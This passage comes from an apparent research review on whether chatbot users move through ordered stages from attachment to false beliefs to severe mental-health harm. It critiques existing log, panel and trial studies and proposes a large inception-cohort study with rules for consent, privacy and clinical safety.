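Companies have far more than 19 chat logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated tool rated each conversation for "reality distortion potential", meaning how far it could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. The tool rated this potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a crisis.

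Vulnerability was more common, but a single snapshot doesn't show whether it comes first. Privacy rules restricted Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether 50 severe conversations came from one person who was getting worse or from 50 people who each had one bad evening.

The study also found that, in conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe potential for several kinds of harm, including distorted beliefs, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues are uncertain why. New Claude models came out around that time, but the kind of people who rate conversations may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

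Only the last explanation involves change within people, and the overall rate can rise without it. Suppose that users who joined in 2024 always have one troubling conversation in 1,000, and those who joined in 2025 always have three. As the 2025 users grow from none of the traffic to half of it, the overall rate doubles from one to two in 1,000, even though no user's own rate has changed.

### Logs that follow the same people

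Something like this has happened with ordinary chatbot use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracks individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Activity and language complexity changed a lot across the population over time, but only a little for most individual users. For Bing Copilot, this seems to be because people who joined later behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. The paper doesn't measure delusions, but it gives good reason not to treat the rise in Claude's feedback data as evidence that individual users got worse.

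Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through 140,000 sessions and found that people quickly develop stable ways of writing to a chatbot. If that also holds for attachment, most users will never go through a long sequence of states. A small minority still could. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, only about six of 7,955 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to affect the overall pattern.

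Companion apps should offer a better chance of observing attachment. Nguyen and colleagues studied donated Character.AI and Replika chats from 110 adults and found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations and signs of harm in 10.5%. They defined the two separately, so the definitions don't determine which comes first, and they state that harm can occur without overreliance. But only 63 of the 130 users in the wider group had usable dates, and half of those 63 had chat histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

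Nguyen and colleagues also excluded transcripts that were only role play. This is sensible for measuring overreliance, but it could remove the start of some sequences. One of the 19 users in the study of delusional spirals began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

*Beyond Her* (2026) followed people through seven days of using role-play companions. All the groups tended to feel better over the course of a day, but the three groups with existing anxiety or distress also had periods of emotional decline during the week. A researcher who looked only at changes within each day would have missed these declines, which began at different times and differed in severity between groups. These differences fit the separate-routes account, although a week is too short to show anyone moving through several stages.

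Logs can also show how often the app, rather than the user, starts the conversation. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains transcripts from ten people over a total of 430 days of use, and the companion wrote first on 217 of those days. If someone goes from chatting twice a week to every day, attachment may be growing, or the app may be sending more messages. Researchers who use chat frequency as a marker need to record who wrote first.

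### What each kind of log can reveal

| Kind of log | What it can reveal about order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Long, dated logs from harmed users | Which state appeared first in each user, and exceptions to a required order | How often the first state leads no further |
| Donated companion chats | Whether attachment and harm occur together or separately | Which came first, if the chats are short or undated |
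| Separate conversations held by a company | The order of events within one conversation, and how common each sign is | Everything that happens between conversations |
| Linked logs from ordinary users | Whether people change over time or new users replace old ones | The course of rare harms, unless the sample is huge |
| Short studies with full transcripts | Changes from day to day, and whether the user or the app started them | Changes over months |

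The first kind comes closest to answering the question, and 11 such logs already exist, but they lack a comparison with people who started in the same way and came to no harm. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. Those cases would provide some of the comparison group if the company kept each person's conversations linked.

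## Panel surveys and randomised experiments that follow users over time

Panel surveys can supply the comparison group that the 19 logs lack, because researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, whether or not those people come to harm. In randomised trials, researchers also assign participants to chatbots or topics at random. But both kinds of study collect data from each person only a few times, and very few participants come to serious harm.

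### The Character.AI panel

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how readily they shared personal things with the chatbots. The table shows how well each answer in the first survey predicted each answer in the second, with the other first-survey answers held constant. The figures marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

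| First survey | Later intensity | Later companionship use | Later self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Companionship use | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.19* |
| Self-disclosure | −0.03* | 0.08* | 0.14 |

Here, intensity of use predicted later companionship and companionship predicted later intensity, as expected from a feedback loop. In a simple one-way sequence from heavy use to companionship, only the first prediction should hold. Companionship could still reasonably be a later stage in which people use the app more, but then an increase in use can't identify the earlier stage, because it also occurs in the later one.

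Self-disclosure predicted neither of the other two. This is some evidence against accounts in which self-disclosure comes before attachment, although an effect that took only a few weeks might not show up a year later.

The link from companionship to later intensity is also fragile. With Zhang and colleagues' second measure of companionship, taken from people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots, the figure fell from 0.40 to 0.03, while intensity still predicted later companionship (0.20). The influence then appears to run only from intensity to companionship.

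The "intensity" scale measures time spent with chatbots, but also how sorry people would be to lose them and how many of them they feel comfortable discussing private matters with. Someone who scores high may already be attached, so the result doesn't show that ordinary use comes first.

By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people (25%) had stopped using the chatbots. More intensive users were more likely to continue, but people who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. If companionship were a stage that is hard to leave, the people who wanted it should have stopped less often.

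Leaving out the people who stopped can make a panel appear to show more forward progression than there was. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). If the 108 who stopped had also started at 52%, and are counted as not describing companionship at the end, the share across all 439 people would have fallen from 52% to 49%.

### Why two surveys can't settle the order

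Intensity and companionship can each predict the other at the next survey even if no user changes. Suppose each user has a fixed fondness for chatbots, and each survey measures intensity and companionship as that fondness plus independent random error with the same variance. Earlier intensity will then predict later companionship with a coefficient of 0.33 after controlling for earlier companionship, and earlier companionship will predict later intensity equally well. Researchers need at least three surveys to separate a person's usual level from real changes.

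The surveys are also a year apart, so they can't show the order of changes within that year. Someone who became attached in March and formed a false belief in June would look the same as someone who formed the belief first. Shorter episodes can be missed entirely. An attachment that begins at a random point in the year and lasts three months has only a 25% chance of being present at the second survey.

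The panel also started too late to test the order of stages. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and about half had used it for more than a year. Such a test needs an inception cohort, a group that researchers follow from the start of use, before anyone knows who will come to harm.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbots more had less in-person contact with others and lower wellbeing. They suggest that chatbot use takes time away from seeing other people. But they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with later use and wellbeing, so the results would look much the same if unhappy people first withdrew from their friends and then turned to the chatbots.

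Surveying people more often helps, but the result can still depend on which measure is used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory.

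### Who disappears between surveys

The Character.AI panel lost 743 members (62.9%). Most had left Prolific, where Zhang and colleagues recruited them, and could no longer be contacted. About 92% of the roughly 478 people still on Prolific took part again. Heavier users were less likely to return, and people with lower wellbeing were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not determine this way whether any of the missing people became seriously ill.

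Dropout can also produce what looks like progression. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17.14% were dependent on AI at first and 24.19% were a semester later. But the number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843, so the number who were dependent rose only from about 867 to 930. If none of those who left had been dependent, the original 867 would have made up 22.6% of those who stayed. That assumption is extreme, but under it, dropout alone could explain most of the rise in the percentage.

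### Sadness in the final week

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 1,996 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting a language model's internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm, chatty and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant to a version and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

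In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Sadness about conversations ending, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less.

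The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the results may not show a sequence in which pleasure fades and attachment takes over. A score that stayed flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points would also give an average slope of 1.92 points a week.

Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". For the first three weeks, agreeing meant being sorry about a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant being sorry that the conversations were over for good. This change in meaning may explain some of the rise in sadness. Sadness also rose among people with the colder versions, which suggests that the end of the conversations contributed a lot to the increase.

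A defender of stages could argue that the attachment had existed for weeks and the ending only revealed it. There is some evidence for this. After the month, people had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot as people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those with the coldest version also said goodbye unusually often.

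A trial could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning users to lose access after two, four or six weeks, with a few days' notice. If people who lost access after six weeks were much sadder than those who lost it after two, attachment would have grown with use. If all groups were equally sad, the sadness would be mainly a response to losing access.

Other signs of attachment didn't follow the same course. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and whether they saw it as a tool or a friend did not clearly change after the first week. A researcher who treated all of these as markers of one state would have to explain why they moved in different directions.

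Kirk and colleagues also sorted the participants by how their own ratings changed:

| Liking | Sadness about endings | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the participants therefore showed the pattern seen in the averages for the warmer chatbots. Even that figure may be too high, because the statistical model pulls each person's slope towards the group's average, which for sadness was upward. Someone whose sadness never changed could be placed in a row where it "rose".

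After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, although most participants still thought it wasn't. This belief is far from a delusion, but it is the closest any of these trials comes to the proposed move from attachment to false belief. Kirk and colleagues measured the belief only at the end of the month, so nobody knows whether it or the attachment changed first. Measuring it weekly would have helped to establish the order.

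### New chatbots and experienced users

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks about their relationships with Replika. The relationships formed gradually, mostly in line with the theory that people grow closer as they reveal more about themselves. But they varied substantially, and technical problems or unpredictable events could set them back. The study provides reasonable support for gradual growth in people who had chosen a companion app, but much weaker support for a series of distinct states.

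*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises an earlier study with the opposite result. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people get acquainted with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, in seven short conversations over three weeks. The participants came to like it less and told it less about themselves. Perhaps Mitsuku was a worse companion than Replika, but the participants also hadn't sought one out.

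Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 existing users of Replika or Character.AI for *How AI Companionship Develops*. They proposed a four-step path in which a user comes to see the chatbot as having a mind, feels a social bond with it, opens up to it, and then becomes attached to or dependent on it. They tested 840 combinations of measures, and nearly all fitted the path. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half of the combinations still fitted.

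Hwang and colleagues take this as partial support for their order. But they measured all four steps in a single survey, so the data don't show which step came first. Swapping the steps shows which order fits the correlations better, and that fit depends partly on how accurately each step was measured.

The second study followed people over time. In it, 110 of the 303 people talked to a new, plain chatbot once a week, and 84 were still doing so in the fourth week. After one conversation, people's attachment to the new chatbot was only 0.30 points below their attachment to their own companion on a seven-point scale, though it should have started low if attachment takes time. The gap widened to 0.79 in week 2 and then shrank to 0.37 and 0.24.

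This pattern is more likely to reflect habits and expectations that people brought with them than a skipped stage followed by a reversal, since their ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. Their relationship with the new chatbot also remained clearly less intense. Opening a new account therefore isn't enough to qualify someone for an inception cohort. Researchers also have to ask about earlier chatbots, or they may record an old attachment as a new one that formed instantly.

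Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They asked about loneliness and social life on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and found no significant difference between the groups in either. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. If the study had ended after two weeks, researchers might have interpreted this difference as the first stage of a progression.

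In one result with a clear time order, people who wanted company more on the first day, before they knew their task, later saw Replika as more humanlike. This shows that an existing need can come before the attribution of a mind, but that order is as compatible with separate routes as with stages. The questionnaire is also an imperfect marker of false belief, since some participants attributed minds to the word games.

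People in the chatbot group talked to Replika every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 people in the word-game group who had kept playing.

### A trial that assigned personal conversations

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a trial that tested one supposed step more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal prompts (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), impersonal prompts, or topics of their own choice.

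The group given personal prompts ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics, though also slightly lonelier. The difference in dependence disappeared among people who talked for longer. This is only weak evidence against the idea that personal talk leads to the next stage, attachment, because answering a set question about gratitude is quite different from gradually coming to confide in a chatbot, and people with a free choice may have talked about personal matters too.

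People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the four-week trial, even after allowing for their earlier scores. But they chose how long to talk, so growing dependence could have caused the longer use. Average daily use hardly changed during the trial, which would be unlikely if most people were moving towards heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how loneliness would have changed without one.

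*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) notes that, in the same trial, participants with personal prompts or a free choice of topic shifted substantially towards preferring an AI over a human for discussing personal issues. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier use changes what people want later. That is plausible, but path dependence doesn't require stages, and the researchers asked about the preference only at the start and the end. The group with personal prompts shifted its preference without becoming more dependent than the group with a free choice, so the change in preference and the change in dependence may not belong to a single step.

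### Short gaps or long studies

The man with the mathematical formula went through his whole spiral in three weeks. A yearly survey would have missed it or recorded only the aftermath, and weekly questions would have recorded perhaps three points. Other people may take a year, so studies need both frequent measurement and a long follow-up, but no existing study combines them.

| Study | Length | Measurements | Took part to the end | Result most relevant to order |
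|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Two surveys | 439 of 1,182 | Use and companionship predicted each other on one measure but not the other |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 12 weeks | Repeated interviews | 25 interviewed | Relationships deepened gradually, with much variation |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Liking every weekday, attachment weekly | 1,820 of 1,996 | Sadness about endings rose mainly in the last week |
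| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Weekly | 84 of 110 | Attachment began high, dipped and recovered |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Main analysis compares start and end | 981 in final sample | Personal prompts did not increase dependence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, plus a follow-up 4 weeks later | Roughly weekly | 155 of 183 | Most people stopped once the trial was over |

Dropout in the trials was low partly because participants were paid. Kirk and colleagues paid people by the hour with weekly bonuses, and Guingrich and Graziano paid extra for using the chatbot or playing the games on more days. These payments keep the data complete, but they also hide one of the most common reversals, which is users getting bored and leaving.

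### From mild changes to severe harm

Even the largest of these trials is too small to show what comes before events as rare as psychosis, mania or delusions. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about one of the 1,820 people who finished Kirk and colleagues' trial would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whether or not they took part in the study. If none of them had developed a delusion, the true risk over the month could still have been as high as about one in 600.

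The volunteers also used chatbots far less than the people in the reported cases. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas the heaviest user in the 19 logs exchanged about 208 messages a day. The average score for emotional dependence at the start was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A small rise from there might mean that someone would now miss ChatGPT a little, but it is almost no help in predicting more serious outcomes, such as who will stop sleeping or contact a space agency.

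Assigning people to use a chatbot may also leave out part of the cause. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes one experiment in which assigned use had no significant effect, but people who used chatbots by choice had a higher risk of problematic use. If whatever leads someone to seek out a chatbot at a bad moment also contributes to the later harm, random assignment removes its influence on who uses the chatbot. This helps trials isolate the chatbot's effect but makes them less able to reproduce how a crisis develops.

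How far researchers can extrapolate from these mild results to severe harm depends on whether harm lies on a single scale or develops in stages. If it lies on a single scale, the small increases seen in volunteers are the lower end of the same process, and researchers could extrapolate cautiously. If the stage model is right, different causes drive the transitions to later stages, so trials that observe a month of mild attachment provide very little evidence about what turns attachment into a fixed false belief.

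## A log study that could confirm or refute ordered stages

To find out whether attachment leads to fixed false beliefs and then to severe harm, researchers need users' messages from the first day of use, a measure of harm that doesn't come from those messages, and enough users to include cases of severe harm. No existing study has all three. The design proposed below combines methods from the studies already described. Its thresholds are judgements, and other researchers might set different ones, but they would have to do so before seeing the data.

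### Following people from the first week

The study would use an inception cohort. A company would invite everyone who opened an account in a given month, and researchers would spend a year following those who agreed. In the first questionnaire, participants would report any earlier use of chatbots, and those who had never confided in one would form the main group.

The questionnaire would also cover loneliness, sleep, psychiatric history and unusual beliefs, since a pre-existing illness could otherwise look like an effect of the chatbot. Participants would answer a few of these questions again every month. Being asked about a strange belief might make someone reconsider it, so a random tenth of participants would answer only at the start and the end. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's would help researchers estimate the effect of the monthly questions.

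For each user-week, meaning one week of one person's messages, coders would mark each state as present, absent or unknown. A week without messages would count as unknown. Researchers would keep the exact times in a separate file, because someone might become attached on Monday and form a false belief by Friday of the same week.

Those times also give a rough measure of lost sleep, which may matter more for some moves than for others. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that people with at least moderate depressive symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for other people. Shift work or a new baby could also explain late-night use, so the monthly survey would still need a question about sleep.

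### Markers that leave the order open

The definition of each state should not mention time or any other state:

| State | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | The user says they love the chatbot or would be upset to lose it | Heavy use, or affection within a story |
| Fixed false belief | The user restates a specific false belief unchanged after meeting a specific contradiction | A strange idea the user is still exploring |
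| Withdrawal | The user reports giving up regular contact with someone | Preferring the chatbot's company |
| Severe harm | A clinician finds a new psychotic disorder, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric hospital stay | Anything that appears only in the chat log |

Some messages will still fit two states. A woman who insists that her chatbot is conscious and loves her expresses attachment and a false belief at once, so neither comes first. Researchers should therefore analyse beliefs about the chatbot separately from beliefs about physics, conspiracies or secret missions.

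An AI model would do most of the coding, and people would check samples of it. Both would see short excerpts in random order, without dates. The coding questions need a "none of these" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the company's analysis tool to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong.

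### Measuring harm outside the log

If researchers judged harm from the messages, the same delusional message could count as both the false belief and the harm it was supposed to lead to. Messages are also a poor guide to how someone is doing. Sehgal and colleagues linked 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people to their answers on a depression questionnaire and tried to predict those answers from the language. Of the people their best model flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The model missed about half of the people with such symptoms. Talk of a secret mission may be easier to recognise than depression, but a user in hospital may send no messages.

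Clinicians can't interview millions of people, so they would have to use a short survey to select whom to interview. Suppose there are 200 severe cases among two million users, and the survey detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Clinicians would then interview about 20,000 people to confirm 160 cases.

If the survey gets the same 37% response rate as Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI panel, only 74 of the 200 cases would answer it. The number would probably be lower, because the most unwell people may be the least likely to reply.

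Medical records would miss fewer cases. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that the University of California, San Francisco, is planning with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. Researchers could likewise link the cohort's logs to medical records for everyone who consented, and use the survey to find harm that never reaches a clinic. The clinicians who confirm the cases should not see the logs.

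### Two million users, a few thousand coded logs

Assuming that one new user in 10,000 comes to severe harm within a year, researchers would need two million new users to observe about 200 cases. They would need 200,000 if the rate were one in 1,000, and 20 million if it were one in 100,000.

The available figures don't narrow this down much. OpenAI's seven in 10,000 is a weekly figure that includes people who were already ill, and Vanderbilt's one in 7,700 covers more than three years of patients already in mental health care.

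Two million people produce up to 104 million user-weeks in a year, but researchers can limit coding to the 200 cases and a random subgroup of 2,000 users, which is at most 114,400 user-weeks. At five minutes per user-week, the reading would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for six people.

Each member of the subgroup represents 1,000 users. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 become attached, which implies about 40,000 in the whole cohort. Suppose also that 120 of the 200 cases were attached before they came to harm. The risk of harm is then 120 in 40,000 (0.3%) for attached users and 80 in 1,960,000 (0.004%) for the rest. The ratio is about 73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 112. Coding all two million logs would narrow the interval but wouldn't change the conclusion.

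However, a random subgroup will contain few people in the rarer states. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or three in 2,000, show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Fixed false beliefs may be rarer still, so researchers studying them would again be looking almost entirely at people who came to harm.

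The remedy is to add two more samples. An automated search would flag users with affectionate messages and users with delusional ones, and researchers would code 500 randomly chosen users from each group. If the search flagged 20,000 users for delusional messages, each of the 500 coded from that group would count as 40 users. The random subgroup would help researchers estimate how many people the search had missed.

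### Decision rules set in advance

Before looking at real logs, the researchers would publish their analysis plan, test it on simulated users who do and don't move through stages, and set aside a random third of the real users for the final comparison of models.

Researchers would start with everyone who became attached and developed a fixed false belief in different weeks, and count how many became attached first. Simulations would estimate the number expected by chance, including when vulnerable people are prone to both attachment and false beliefs, and the beliefs take longer to develop. A reasonable rule is that the observed share who became attached first must exceed 95% of the simulated shares and be at least ten percentage points above their average. If 125 of 150 people became attached first and the simulations averaged 105, the result would pass.

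Researchers would next count the people who skip attachment. Both sides would agree beforehand on the shortest attachment that counts as a stage, such as one day. A skip would count only if the user's record was complete and two readers found no attachment at least that long before the belief. In principle, one such person would refute the strong claim, but readers make mistakes. Suppose 200 users with false beliefs have complete records, and the readers overlook a real attachment in 2% of them. About four people would then wrongly appear to have skipped it. Error alone would produce nine or more apparent skips only about 2% of the time, so nine is a sensible threshold for rejecting the claim.

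If nobody in the sample skips attachment, the true share of people who do could still be as high as 1.5%. Reversals don't refute a stage model, but someone who recovers from both states and later forms a new false belief without becoming attached again would count as a skip.

The researchers would then estimate how much becoming attached raises the rate at which false beliefs begin, after adjusting for loneliness, earlier illness and the other baseline answers. Under the proposed rule, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio must be above 2. They would also test whether each move has its own causes. If 200 people made each of two moves, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the effect of loneliness if the hazard ratio per standard deviation of loneliness was about 1.3 times as large for one move as for the other. Smaller differences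 would probably go undetected.

Finally, the researchers would fit a staged model, a single-scale model, a feedback model and a several-routes model to data from two-thirds of the users and see which best predicted the data from the remaining third. They would favour the staged model only if it predicted best in at least 95% of repeated samples drawn from those held-out users. A tie would not count as support for stages, since the other models can explain the data without them.

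| Result | Weak claim: attachment usually comes first | Strong claim: attachment is a distinct stage that must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment comes first in most users, and more often than in the simulations | Confirmed | Still possible |
| Attachment comes first in most users, but no more often than in the simulations | True, but common markers or shared vulnerability could explain it | Weakened |
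| Belief comes first in at least half of users with complete records | Refuted | Refuted |
| Nine or more of 200 users with complete records skip attachment | Unaffected | Refuted |
| Attachment doesn't raise the rate of new false beliefs | Unaffected | Refuted, if the estimate is precise |
| The same causes drive every move | Unaffected | Refuted, if the estimates are precise |
| A model without stages predicts held-out users better | Unaffected | Weakened |
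| Attachment passes the tests of order and rate, fewer than nine users skip it, causes differ between moves and the staged model wins | Confirmed | Confirmed, though rare exceptions remain possible |

The study might well find something between the two claims. Suppose attachment comes first in 85% of users and the other 15% skip it, and that loneliness drives the first move and lost sleep the second. The strong claim would be false, but the results would largely meet the 1998 criteria for a stage theory. They would also justify a randomised trial of help matched to each stage.

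### Other chatbots and deleted chats

A company sees only what people write to its own chatbot. If 10% of 200 believers had become attached to another company's chatbot, 20 would appear to have skipped attachment, more than twice the threshold. The study would then reject the theory even if it were true, so it can count someone as having skipped a stage only if their record is complete.

The monthly survey should ask which other chatbots people use and what for. Some people will also share their logs from those chatbots. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a commercial panel that paid people who chose to share them. A similar panel could ask each member for their histories from every chatbot they use.

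Deleted chats cause a similar problem. Someone who has recovered from a delusion may delete the chats from that period out of embarrassment, and a history downloaded later would show no sign of it. Coding each week's chats soon after the week ends would preserve the labels, but only if participants had agreed to this at the start. Otherwise, researchers should record when chats were deleted and mark the affected weeks as unknown.

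### Consent and privacy

Most people probably won't agree to share their chats. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 21% of Character.AI users (237 of 1,131) donated their histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 27% of participants in an earlier study (767 of 2,884) completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories. At these rates, a company would have to invite 7.5 to 9.5 million new users to recruit two million.

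People who become suspicious during the study are likely to leave it, especially if they decide that the chatbot is spying on them. Researchers should record the date of each withdrawal, since a cluster of withdrawals may be a sign of trouble. They should also ask participants at the start what should happen to their data if they become too ill to decide.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which built simulated users from donated chat histories, warns that long histories can identify people even after researchers have removed the identifying details. Weekly labels for a year of conversations are safer than the text, and Mehta and colleagues point out that models like theirs need only the labels. But a husband might still recognise his wife from the week she declared her love for a chatbot and the week she went into hospital. The labels should therefore stay on a secure computer, with dates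 replaced by the number of weeks since sign-up, which preserves the order of events.

### When someone is in danger

If researchers see that a participant is planning suicide, they have to help, and the help changes the path they are studying. Suppose that without help, 200 people would come to severe harm, 160 of them after a fixed false belief and 40 with no warning. If the researchers' help prevents half of the 160 cases, the study will record 80 cases that followed a false belief and 40 that came without warning. The share that followed a false belief will fall from 80% to 67%, making harm without warning look more common than it would have been.

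Researchers can't avoid this, but they can record every offer of help as a dated event. The analysis should then estimate how much harm would have occurred without help, under several assumptions, and report whether the conclusion about order depends on those assumptions. Ending someone's record on the day they receive help isn't enough, because the people who receive it are likely to be the ones who were getting worse.

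The study also needs a separate clinical team to review urgent messages as they arrive, with names and dates visible, because the coders see shuffled excerpts months later, too late to help anyone. An AI coder can't do this review alone. Mehta and colleagues say that their own labelling system is unsuitable for deciding who needs help, and that false flags could stigmatise people or lead to unwarranted interventions.

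Companies also intervene. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the company would soon introduce a "trusted contact" feature for adults. If such a feature arrives halfway through the year, people who signed up just before or after it will follow different paths. The company would have to give researchers the date of every change to its safeguards and models.

### Who could supply the logs

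Anthropic has come closest to opening its data. Its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The groups were free to publish unwelcome results, but they received only summaries, and Anthropic found the process slow and costly.

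The pilot's privacy rules would prevent a study of the order of stages. Each project drew a new random sample of conversations, so nobody could follow a user from week to week. The tool also dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially, which could remove the rare cases that matter most here. A cohort study would require changing these rules. According to the appendix, Anthropic would revisit its privacy assumptions if it ever supported research that follows people over time.

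OpenAI's schemes are further from what the study needs. In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside economists to use some of its usage data but ruled out sharing conversations "under any circumstances" (OpenAI, 2026). Its earlier programme for research on AI and mental health, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (OpenAI, 2025), offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. The applications show that many researchers are interested, but they would still need to get the logs elsewhere.

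European law may eventually require companies to share the data needed for such a study. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that approved researchers can request unpublished data about risks to society, including serious harm to mental wellbeing, and may have to analyse it in a secure environment. Authorities normally have 80 working days to act on an application.

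It is unclear whether this will cover ordinary chats. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, but they think the chat function might count as a "related system". The duties begin in January 2027. Even if researchers obtain chats this way, they will need consent to link the chats to surveys and medical records.

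### Reanalysing the 19 logs

A full cohort would take years to arrange, so researchers should start with easier studies. The easiest would use the labels that Mehta and colleagues plan to release from their 19 users. The team fitted its own models on a 2018 laptop, so computing power is no obstacle.

A reanalysis could compare the feedback model with one in which conversations switch between an ordinary and a delusional state. It could also allow for coding errors, including the 20% of delusional user messages that the AI coder missed. Researchers could fit both models to 18 of the 19 users, test the predictions on the remaining user, and repeat this until each user has been left out once.

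The labels can't show whether attachment comes first, because they record only delusions. Without dates, they also can't show how a user changed over several months. If the switching model performed better, that would be evidence for distinct states within conversations but not for the proposed order.

### Donated histories with repeated surveys

A downloaded history may go back to a person's first message, so researchers can recruit people today and still see how their use began. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who obtained their data using their rights under European data protection law. Sehgal and colleagues linked histories to survey answers, but surveyed people only once, about their symptoms over the previous two weeks. Asking the same questions every two weeks for six months would show whether a person's mood changed before or after their messages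 did.

Making donation easy should improve the sample. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that complicated instructions deter people. ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for social science, describes a study in which an assistant sat with students and guided them through the download.

Some people will still send too little to be useful. Nguyen and colleagues began with 303 companion-app users. Of these, 167 agreed to donate, but 37 of them sent only screenshots of fragments. People also drop out later. When researchers went back to the 767 ChatGPT donors for another study, they received usable histories from 425.

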